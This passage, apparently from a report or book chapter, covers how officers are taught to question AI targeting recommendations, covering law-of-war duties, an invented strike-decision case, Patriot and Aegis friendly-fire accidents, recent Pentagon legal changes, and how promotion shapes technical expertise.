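Warner and colleagues give more credit to the discussions with leaders than to the film clips. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, Terry and McQuinn's 2018 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compares formal teaching with the influence of the people around a soldier. Bell led the research for this part of the report, which involved 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers.

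In one experiment, soldiers advised their commander on whether to strike an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilian casualties were likely. One group read that the unit's legal officer thought the strike would violate the law of war. A second group read that most of the unit thought it unethical, a third read both, and a control group read neither. Australian officers turned against the strike most when they read both, and they responded more strongly than enlisted soldiers. A second experiment varied the share of the unit that objected. Support for restraint grew as the share rose to half, but additional objectors made less difference after that.

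A targeting team may take a lawyer's warning more seriously if an analyst or two has already expressed unease. This could be a hidden drawback of automation, because a team that replaces most of its analysts with software has fewer people who might object.

The report also describes an exercise at Australia's Royal Military College. Instructors kept cadets short of food and sleep for a week and tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts, and many went along. The cadets were shocked when they later heard anonymised recordings of themselves, and said this had taught them more than anything else about the need for firm principles before combat. A staff college could run a similar exercise with AI. A tired team would work through 60 sound recommendations from an AI system and then receive an unlawful one, while a senior officer on the phone asked why the team was taking so long.

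Australian and Philippine soldiers generally rated military lawyers poorly as teachers because the lawyers had no direct combat experience. Someone who has approved strikes should probably teach alongside the lawyer. The strongest influence on junior soldiers was the example of junior non-commissioned officers, who do not attend staff college. Strong loyalty within a unit can also work against the law, since soldiers may lie to protect each other.

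Bell's work underlies both the cadet surveys and this chapter, and the ICRC promotes law-of-war training around the world. The findings are plausible, but confirmation from another source would be useful.

### When norms become inconvenient

The survey of West Point cadets in *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above* tested a different kind of restraint, towards politics. The same researchers later published two fuller analyses. *What Makes a Military Professional?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2022) reports that about a quarter of cadets dropped professional norms when these clashed with party loyalty. *Following Orders or Following the Oath?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2024) calls a similar pattern "selective endorsement". Both articles use the same survey from the winter of 2019–20, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

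According to Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020), 28 percent of the cadets surveyed said they would not resist civilian orders that threatened democratic traditions. Eugene Fidell, a specialist in military law, called the question vague. Jim Golby, a former West Point instructor, thought those cadets had most likely arrived with such attitudes. If so, the academy failed to change these attitudes rather than instilling them.

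The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports a similar gap between principle and practice in a June 2025 poll of 818 active-duty troops. Only 9 percent said they would obey any order, but 69 percent of those asked first about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city said they would obey it. Spending a few minutes on questions about the duty to disobey beforehand lowered that share to 56 percent, still a majority.

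The article doesn't explain how the researchers confirmed that their respondents were serving, which can be a serious problem. For *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2022) hired a reputable company to survey current and former members of the US Army and judged 81.8 percent of the responses invalid. Many respondents couldn't answer a basic question about saluting. The reminder's effect is still worth testing on targeting staffs, for instance by requiring officers to write one sentence on why a target is lawful before they approve it.

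Officers can also be too willing to disobey. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes a survey of 221 officers at three war colleges in 2020–21, about 18 percent of those invited. Just over 87 percent thought that a senior officer could, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful order that was immoral or unwise and still be loyal to a higher good. About 35 percent supported "slow-rolling" an immoral order, or delaying it from within. Nearly a third had received no military education on the ethics of orders that are lawful but awful. An officer who quietly ignores lawful civilian decisions about AI endangers democratic control, even with good motives. Schools therefore need to teach the difference between an unlawful order, which an officer must refuse, and an unwise one, which an officer may argue against.

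### What the officer must be able to ask

Three duties in the law of war apply to every attack, whether or not AI proposed it. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means doing what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and stopping the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. A score from an AI system does not satisfy any of these duties by itself, so the officer has to ask what the score is based on.

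| Duty | Questions for the staff or the system |
|---|---|
| Distinction | What exactly does the score measure? How old is the evidence? Do two sources really come from one? What would this look like if the person were a civilian? |
| Proportionality | Who counted the civilians, when and how? What will the enemy be unable to do after the strike? |
| Precaution | What could we check in the time available? Would another weapon, hour or place do less harm? Can we still call it off after launch? |

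If nobody can answer an officer's question about a target that software has flagged, that should affect how the officer judges the target as well as the software. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to say that commanders must presume people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. A blank field in a targeting display shouldn't count as evidence that a target is military.

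### A recommendation with 12 minutes to decide

An invented case, adapted from the ICRC's bomb-maker example, shows how the questions work under pressure. At 16:00 a decision-support system recommends a strike on a two-storey house in a residential street. It identifies the target as a bomb-maker, with a score of 91 percent, and estimates that two civilians are inside. A major has the authority to approve the strike. The armed drone overhead has enough fuel to stay for another 12 minutes.

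The major first asks what happens if nobody strikes by 16:12. The intelligence officer replies that a second drone can arrive at 16:50 and that there is no sign of an attack planned for today. The deadline is set by the first drone's fuel. Waiting could let the man escape, but as far as anyone knows it won't lead to any deaths this afternoon.

By 16:04 an analyst has found out that the score is the probability that a phone in the house is the one linked to the bomb-maker. If the bomb-maker has that phone with him four times out of five, the chance that he is in the house is 0.91 × 0.8, or about 73 percent. An informant placed him in the street nine days ago, but the system used that report to link the phone to him, so it is not separate confirmation.

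The major then asks about the figure of two civilians. It is an average for houses of that size, and nobody has counted who went in. The video shows two small bicycles by the door, and the house shares a wall with its neighbour.

At 16:08 the major reaches the legal adviser, who says that nobody can judge proportionality without a better idea of who is inside. The law requires feasible checks, and one is 42 minutes away. A smaller weapon might spare the neighbours, but it would not resolve the doubt about the man's identity.

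At 16:10 the major declines to approve the strike, keeps the first drone over the house until it has to leave, requests the second and writes down the reasons. Nobody will be watching the house between 16:12 and 16:50, and the bomb-maker may leave in that time. The major should tell the commander this plainly, because the commander is entitled to know the risk of holding back.

The answer could be different if the analyst saw men loading a bomb into a car outside, ten minutes' drive from a crowded market. Waiting would then endanger other civilians, there would be less time for checks, and the advantage of stopping the car would be much greater. A strike on the car might be lawful even if the major still didn't know who was in the house. A rule requiring the same checks in both cases would be wrong in one of them.

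### What a refusal requires

A major who turns down an AI system's recommendation is not disobeying an order, because software can't give orders. The major's position changes if a colonel orders the strike. American troops must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, but military law presumes that an order is lawful, so people who refuse do so at their own risk. The Conversation states that following orders is no defence. The American rule is slightly more forgiving, allowing the defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

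The duty to refuse "manifestly unlawful" orders works best for obvious crimes, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An AI-assisted strike rarely looks like one. The officer sees a name, a location and a score, and the attack might be unlawful because nobody carried out a necessary check. Teaching officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders will therefore miss many of the cases that matter. Officers also need to practise the smaller act of objecting before a bad strike becomes a direct order.

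An objection is more useful if it is specific. The major could tell the colonel that nobody knows how many people are inside, that a drone available from 16:50 can help find out, and that the law requires feasible checks. If the colonel still insists, the major can ask to have the order logged and to have the higher headquarters' lawyer join the call. If the major concludes that the strike would be unlawful, the remaining duty is to refuse openly and report the order, though a court-martial might later find that the order was lawful.

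Some troops in the 2025 poll imagined avoiding an unlawful order by going absent or "becoming violently ill". The strike would then pass to whoever is next on duty, though this might ease the officer's conscience. Research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, described in The Conversation, found that refusals are most effective when people defend them openly, and that one refusal makes it easier for others to refuse.

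### Lawyers and protection since 2025

The major in the example depended on other people. The legal adviser had to answer the phone and be willing to give unwelcome advice. Staff who specialise in civilian harm could have supplied a better estimate of who was inside. The major also needed somewhere to take an objection if the colonel ignored it, and some assurance that objecting wouldn't hurt the major's next evaluation. Since early 2025 the Pentagon has changed most of these supports.

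In February 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's top lawyer had already left, and *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) reports that the acting replacement stayed in place. According to AP, Hegseth told reporters that the lawyers were not "well-suited" to give recommendations on lawful orders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports that he also said he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and don't act as "roadblocks". ABC 17 News reports that a week before Berger's dismissal, a right-wing social media account accused him of defying Hegseth's policies against diversity programmes, and that the Army denied it.

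A defence secretary is entitled to advisers he trusts, and an overly cautious lawyer can stop lawful operations. Critics object mainly that these posts are not political. *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025) called the move unprecedented, because nobody expects military lawyers to change with the administration. Steven Lepper, a retired general and military lawyer, told Military Times (*Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system*, 2026) that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers were slowing battlefield decisions. In *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, Maurer (2025) warns against expecting too much of lawyers in tactical units, where institutional obstacles keep them from guarding against misuse of the military. These lawyers advise commanders but can't veto strikes, so they need the support of senior lawyers all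 the more.

Early in 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, Hegseth ordered a "ruthless" review of military legal offices, arguing that they had become bloated and kept lawyers away from commanders in the field (TAG24, *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*). Moving lawyers closer to operations would help an officer with 12 minutes to decide. But the administration has also moved lawyers away from operations, using roughly 600 as immigration judges and special federal prosecutors, according to Ioanes (2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*). Republican lawmakers had removed a provision to limit such assignments earlier in June (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs in civilian roles*).

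In 2025 Hegseth also disbanded the Military Justice Review Panel, 13 independent experts who reported to Congress, and in May 2026 he replaced it with a board that reports to him. He said the board would cut bureaucracy and help commanders "lead decisively". Ira Rushing, a National Guard lawyer, told Military Times that parts of the system do need reform, including appeals boards with backlogs of almost two years. Later in 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. Rutledge's *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* quotes experts who see a worrying pattern of departures, but Widmar gave family reasons, and his case alone isn't evidence of pressure.

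A 2022 Pentagon plan added the civilian harm specialists to military commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress also wrote into law. In March 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the centre and a related policy office. Without such staff, an officer with less time and training for the task will probably have to question estimates like the "two civilians" in the example.

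Officers can still take objections to their chain of command, an inspector general or Congress, and federal law prohibits reprisals for such reports. That protection does not cover refusing an order, so a major who declines to strike depends on a court agreeing that the order was unlawful. In September 2025 Hegseth announced an overhaul of the inspector general system, including an end to anonymous complaints. He argued that people had used complaints to derail careers. That does happen, but a junior officer who doubts a targeting system that a general supports has an obvious reason to want anonymity.

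In November 2025, six Democratic lawmakers with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video reminding troops that they must refuse illegal orders (The Nation, 2026). Within a week, the Pentagon announced an investigation of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Military law already includes this duty, and officers are taught it. Instructors who teach it now may have to explain why a retired officer came under investigation after repeating it.

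## Carrying what is taught into doctrine, crews and daily practice

An officer who leaves staff college determined to question machines joins a unit that already has default settings for its equipment, a set crew size and drills everyone knows. Much of this comes from doctrine, a force's official written teaching on how to fight and use its equipment. A few months of daily practice can reinforce or undo what the college taught.

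The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis allow something close to a natural comparison. Both weapons use radar to find aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down without anyone pressing a button, but the two services have operated them with different habits for some 40 years. Like people who supervise AI, the crews must decide whether to believe a screen when there is little time to check it. Neither weapon is AI in the modern sense, because engineers wrote the rules that a modern classifier would learn from data.

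### Similar machines

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the settings of the two systems. Both systems rely partly on a friend-or-foe signal, a coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send when a radar queries them.

| Setting | What the machine does | What the crew does | Name in Aegis | Name in Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and follows an object | Labels it friend, unknown or hostile | Manual identification | Manual identification |
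| Automatic identification | Labels the object from its position, speed and signals | Decides what to shoot at | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Semi-automatic firing | Picks out the threatening objects | Orders each shot | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| Automatic firing | Fires at anything that meets set conditions | Can halt the shot | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

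(On an Aegis ship, "doctrine" also means a rule that the crew can switch on in the computer.)

If a distracted crew does nothing, semi-automatic firing (the third row) may let an enemy missile through, while automatic firing (the fourth row) may kill friendly forces.

Some of the difference between the services may come from the equipment rather than from how they taught people to use it. An Aegis crew can switch on the automatic identification functions separately. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes its automatic feature in *Patriot Wars* as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" that gives operators few chances to influence it.

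### How Patriot crews learned to trust the machine

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little chance of meeting a friendly aircraft. Patriot operates in lower, much more crowded airspace. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

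That changed with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was delighted, though how many Scuds the crews hit is still in dispute. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 the official manual made automatic engagement the default.

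Crews learned the same lesson from drills as from the manual. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, Hawley (2007) found that crews rehearsed air battles much as they rehearsed packing up and moving the battery, and evaluators checked whether they completed the routine. Crews that performed the routine well believed they were ready for combat, and the Army often gave inexperienced people the posts that controlled firing. Hawley sums up the culture of the time as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." In a July 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied" (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire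 problems* (2003)).

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify objects it detected, but that knowledge never reached the lessons, the drills or the units' written procedures. The lieutenant at the console had learned to trust the system's classifications.

### Three deaths in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew followed its rules for self-defence and fired, killing both airmen. The minister's statement in Hansard (2004) lists several contributing causes, including the failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment and Patriot's wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the friend-or-foe equipment had seemed to the airmen to be working.

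The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, so it lacked a wider picture of who was flying. Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), quotes a British inquiry that put it at about a minute. Even a minute is too short for a crew to learn for the first time that its system can be wrong.

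Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders now wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but ordered its launchers to standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made them ready. About a week later, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries under that headquarters were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the false missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

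The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, gives a different account, which Brookings cites. It says Patriot recommended a launch and the operator approved it "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The public record does not settle whether an officer gave an order without realising what the system would do in response, or an operator approved the system's recommendation without checking it. The second version would satisfy any rule that a human must approve each shot.

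The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and stopped at least eight. But the board found three shortfalls. The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Crews ran Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack.

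That attack never came. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, even though that amounted to only about one mistake per 20,000 sorties. A default that is sensible when the sky is full of enemy missiles becomes dangerous when almost everything in it is friendly, even if the machine works exactly as before.

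Brookings reports that a newer Army manual lets crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This change is an improvement, but it depends on Patriot classifying the target correctly. By itself, it would probably not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile.

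### The Navy's more sceptical crews

The Army also tried to copy the Navy. It concluded that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an air battle, and tested a larger command post modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis ship. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the automatic functions are on. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns that the friend-or-foe equipment may not be working and tells crews to seek confirmation from as many aircraft as possible. They conclude that the Navy built in a preference for human decisions and the Army one for the machine's.

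The manual is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It appeared three years after the worst accident in the history of Aegis, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from that accident rather than what the crew involved had been taught. The same passage tells officers to assume that a contact is an enemy if they get no reply and are short of time, so a crew that doubts its equipment can still be quick to shoot.

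On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air flight appeared on its radar. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship. The cruiser's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

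In this case people made the wrong decision even though the machine's output was correct. A rule requiring a human to decide on every shot would have changed nothing, because a human did decide. Keeping a person in control protects against the machine's errors only if that person can read its output correctly under fire, and it does not prevent the person's own errors.

A more recent case suggests that the Navy's scepticism can fade. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first ejected just before the missile arrived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

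The ship's team had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships there. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the friend-or-foe system was failing and the people on watch did not know. The *Gettysburg* commanded air defence for the carrier's group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that the identification system and the data link between ships and aircraft were working. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop until nearly five minutes after the first report of the shooting.

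This was close to the mistake the 1991 manual had warned about but not prevented. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates firmly correcting a commander's mistake. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that a proper assessment of the risk, which he had failed to make, would have "inspired a questioning attitude".

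People have died under both services' approaches, and the evidence doesn't show which is safer. The Navy's worst accident killed far more people than the Army's, but it involved an airliner, and two or three accidents are too few for a comparison. Nobody has published how many aircraft each system tracked, or how often crews caught an error in time. A more cautious conclusion is that a service can choose how much its crews trust a machine.

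### Three explanations

Ding compares three explanations for such accidents, and each gives officers something different to do.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning that complex and fast systems will have them sooner or later. An organisation that runs such a system needs fixed rules and central control, because one step follows another within seconds. It also needs people on the spot who are free to improvise when parts of the system affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and it can't fully have both.

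The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory best. It combined a false track from interfering radars, a standby rule that was only days old, and an order that the launchers' software treated as permission to fire. The standby rule was itself a safety measure, the kind of addition Perrow expected to cause new accidents. Something similar may have happened on the *Vincennes*. One reconstruction suggests that Aegis changed the airliner's track number and gave the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have heard about a descending plane.

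The theory explains the Tornado shootdown much less well, because testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and nobody fixed the fault or taught crews about it. The *Gettysburg*'s equipment had also been failing for weeks. Even where accidents are unavoidable, officers can slow the machine down when the threat allows, and make errors less deadly. The Defense Science Board recommended one such measure, safe corridors for aircraft returning to base.

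A more hopeful school of research studies "high reliability organisations", such as nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. People in these organisations look for small failures, defer to whoever knows most, and give authority to the person closest to the problem. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units still did not qualify as one, partly because routine Army postings moved people on before they became proficient. This research explains much about the rote drills on Patriot and the silence around the captain of the *Gettysburg*.

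But reliability is easy to lose. Aircraft carrier flight decks are a standard example of reliability in this literature, yet the *Truman* lost another jet in May 2025 when a wire meant to stop it on landing failed. Investigators found poor maintenance, too few people and insufficient training. Ding also objects that even an experienced Patriot crew would have had very little time or information to overrule the system. Still, officers can act on this explanation more than on the others, because they decide who sits at the console, how long the crew trains together and what happens to a sailor who tells the captain to stop.

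Ding's own explanation starts much earlier, with how software is developed. Most American military software has followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it near the end, when correcting a bad design costs too much. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents, which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage.

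The Aegis display on the *Vincennes* did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Controllers had to work this out during a battle by comparing altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used forerunners of Aegis in combat, had argued in the 1970s for displaying the rate and ended up screaming at his boss. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The official investigation mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

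Jaffe's account is a recollection from after the disaster, and hindsight usually makes warnings sound clearer. Ding's better evidence is a report by congressional auditors, who finished their interviews before the accident. They found that crews in Aegis trials could work out roughly when the test targets would come and from where. But other Aegis ships used the same kind of display without shooting down an airliner, so design can't be the whole explanation.

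The collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* gives all three theories some support. On 21 August 2017 the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, in some of the busiest waters in the world, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier the captain had put the ship's navigation system into backup mode, which removed some safeguards and let several stations take over the steering. The crew were exhausted and had too little training on the system, and they became confused about which station controlled which propeller.

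The captain had grown used to backup mode partly because he didn't understand some of the automated functions. This workaround made the ship less safe, although high reliability theorists generally approve when experienced people work around a procedure. The designers had also replaced mechanical controls with touch screens without consulting the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the people responsible for the software to account.

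Ding's fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, American planners used a scheduling tool from Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, to direct 2,627 flights in a 17-day operation that carried more than 120,000 people. The surge in flights overloaded the tool. Kessel Run's engineers, who were used to working with its users, introduced several fixes within 12 hours. By contrast, a contractor following the waterfall model had spent a decade on an earlier project with little involvement from users.

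This case is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs. It is much weaker evidence about accidents, as Ding partly concedes, because it covers one mission and a scheduling error is easier to recover from than a missile launch. The selection of the other three cases is also a problem, because they all ended in disaster, while much of the period's military software that did not came from the same waterfall process. To estimate how much the process adds to the risk, a researcher would also need to study systems that never had an accident.

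Ding seems right that crews often inherit problems they can't train away. Even an officer without much say over what the force buys can volunteer crews for early trials, report faults in writing and refuse to call a design flaw a training problem. But faster development makes it harder to keep crews trained, because a crew whose software changes every month has to relearn it far more often than one that waits a decade for an upgrade.

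### What to settle before using an AI system

The checklist below is for a commander whose unit has just received an AI system. It applies to both weapons and decision-support systems. In a decision-support system, the default might determine whether analysts see the recommendation before they give their own answer, or whether a target moves forward if nobody objects.

| Matter | What the commander should have in writing | Case that shows why |
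|---|---|---|
| Default setting | The setting for each kind of threat, and the conditions that end it | Patriot stayed automatic when almost everything in the sky was friendly |
| Who may change it | One named post can give the machine more freedom; anyone on watch can call a halt; every station can see the current setting | An order to ready the launchers became an order to fire |
| Crew qualification | The whole team passes together, including its headquarters, and passes again when key people leave | The *Gettysburg* had spent seven days in 45 with its group |
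| Failure drills | Unannounced exercises with a dead sensor, a wrong label and a lost data link | The *Gettysburg*'s watch did not know that identification was failing |
| Requalification after updates | A plain list of what changed, and a test before the crew uses the new version on operations | Boeing did not explain new 737 Max software properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people |

The conditions for the default should rest on facts that the machine doesn't supply. Patriot's newer rule doesn't do this, because it relies on Patriot to tell an aircraft from a missile. It would be better to base the condition on how many friendly aircraft are due in the area that hour, or on whether the enemy has launched anything that day.

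Letting anyone call a halt is risky because a nervous sailor could stop a ship's defence during a real attack. Overly cautious senior commanders can also stop a defence that is needed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. A commander should therefore have crews practise halting and resuming, and time both.

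Qualification needs more test cases than most units would think to run. Suppose a crew misses one machine error in five. If an examiner plants ten errors, that crew will still catch all ten, and qualify, about one time in nine. With 30 errors spread over several exercises, it will get a perfect score only about once in 800 attempts. Crews must also qualify by meeting a performance standard rather than just completing the training. Hawley reports that when the Army trained soldiers for a test of new Patriot software in 2005–06, they completed the scheduled training without reaching the performance standards. Errors like those of 2003 then recurred in the test.

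Updates are harder to handle with AI that learns from data, because retraining can change its answers in ways even the developer can't list. The unit, or a test centre on its behalf, can keep a fixed set of old cases with known answers and run the old and new versions on it. The crew then studies the cases where the two disagree, particularly those the new version now gets wrong. If the answers are the same and only the menus have moved, an hour at the console may be enough. When a fix can't wait, as in Kabul, the crew should install it and return to a more manual setting until it has passed the test.

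## Making careers and promotion reward technical expertise

A commander who keeps a new system on a restricted setting until the crew passes its tests accepts a delay that superiors may dislike. What happens to that commander's career partly determines whether other officers do the same. Promotion also determines how much technical knowledge a force's senior officers have, because armed forces rarely hire colonels from outside and need about 20 years to produce one.

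### Why a technology spreads or stalls

The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces seldom innovate when left alone, because change upsets their routines and threatens careers built on the old way of fighting. In his account, civilian leaders force change when a foreign threat frightens them, often with help from a maverick officer who has the expertise they lack. His best-known case is British air defence in the 1930s. The Royal Air Force preferred bombers, but ministers alarmed by Germany insisted on more fighters, and Hugh Dowding of Fighter Command combined them with radar in the system that won the Battle of Britain. If Posen is right, AI should spread fastest in the uses that worry ministers, such as drones, and slowly in routine ones, such as maintenance records. Adoption may also stall when those ministers leave office.

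Stephen Peter Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that British airmen had worked on air defence since the First World War, so ministers only sped up a change already under way. In peacetime, Rosen argued, change comes from respected senior officers who have a new idea of how to win and create a promotion path for younger officers who master it. The model for this is Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain who ran the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933. Moffett kept aviators in the Navy's main career track instead of a separate corps, and a 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers with aviation qualifications. Few aviators were senior enough to command carriers, so established officers retrained, including Ernest King, who earned his wings at 48 and led the Navy in the Second World War. Britain's navy had carriers first, but the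 Royal Air Force controlled most of its aviation between the wars, and few British admirals had flown.

On Rosen's account, AI will change a force only as captains who understand it become colonels and generals. A lieutenant commissioned in 2026 would become a brigadier general in about 2050, which is far too late. King's example suggests it would be faster to retrain promising officers in mid-career and require the qualification for command.

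Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) treats culture as the main influence on how armies choose to fight. When France cut conscript service to one year in 1928, its officers concluded that the army had to fight defensively, because they believed only long-serving soldiers could attack. The law didn't require this, but they couldn't imagine using one-year conscripts any other way. Similarly, officers who prize speed may see AI as a way to find targets faster and never think to ask for software that looks for evidence that a target is not valid. Kier's theory is hard to use for forecasting because it is difficult to tell in advance which beliefs will matter.

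Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adoption of a military innovation depends on money and on how much an organisation must change. Suicide bombing is cheap, so money can't explain why younger armed groups took it up more readily, while older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, mostly did not. For AI, this suggests that chatbots will spread quickly because they are cheap and fit existing jobs, as the rapid take-up of GenAI.mil seems to confirm. Software that takes work or authority away from a staff section may stall even if it is free.

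These theories are partly compatible. The American effort has plenty of civilian pressure and money, but it most clearly lacks Rosen's promotion path.

### What happens after graduation

Armed forces often fail to use the skills they teach. More than 11,000 service members were taking degrees at military institutions in 2022, but RAND's *Intellectual Firepower*, a review of officer education that Congress ordered, found that "post-graduation assignments often do not build on the skills that graduates learn". Marine Corps Times (2024) reported that technical courses usually led to matching jobs and that the problem was with general courses in strategy and operations. Charles Goldman, who co-wrote the review, said the services had mostly not worked out what officers at each level need to know, and that many people therefore treated school as a formality.

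For AI, the review suggests that the Army will probably find a suitable job for an officer who learns to build a classifier. It is more likely to disregard staff college training in how to question a classifier's output when it chooses a major's post.

The complaint that officers' assignments don't match their schooling is old. Bowhers (2012) opens with a congressional finding that the disconnect between joint schooling and joint assignments had become "a common practice". An earlier RAND study, which Federal News Network describes, found that some officers completed the second phase of their joint schooling only after the joint job it should have prepared them for. Hanser, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Air Force Professional Military Education*, urged the Air Force to give graduates more relevant assignments.

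A May 2025 Pentagon policy could help. It told the services to move people less often and adjust their career paths accordingly. *Considering U.S. Air Force Culture When Modifying Career Development Pathways* (Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) examines this change for the Air Force. An officer who stays four years in a post may still be there when a system he or she approved starts to fail. But a longer tour leaves less time for the command jobs that promotion boards want to see.

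### The Army's AI Scholars

The Army has one programme that does use what its officers learn, and it faced the same shortage of time. Since 2019 the AI Scholars programme has sent about 20 lieutenants and captains a year to graduate school, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University. They then spend 24 to 36 months building software at the Army's AI centre in Pittsburgh, according to the U.S. Army's *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates*. Scholars built CamoGPT, a secure chatbot that the armed forces were using well before GenAI.mil.

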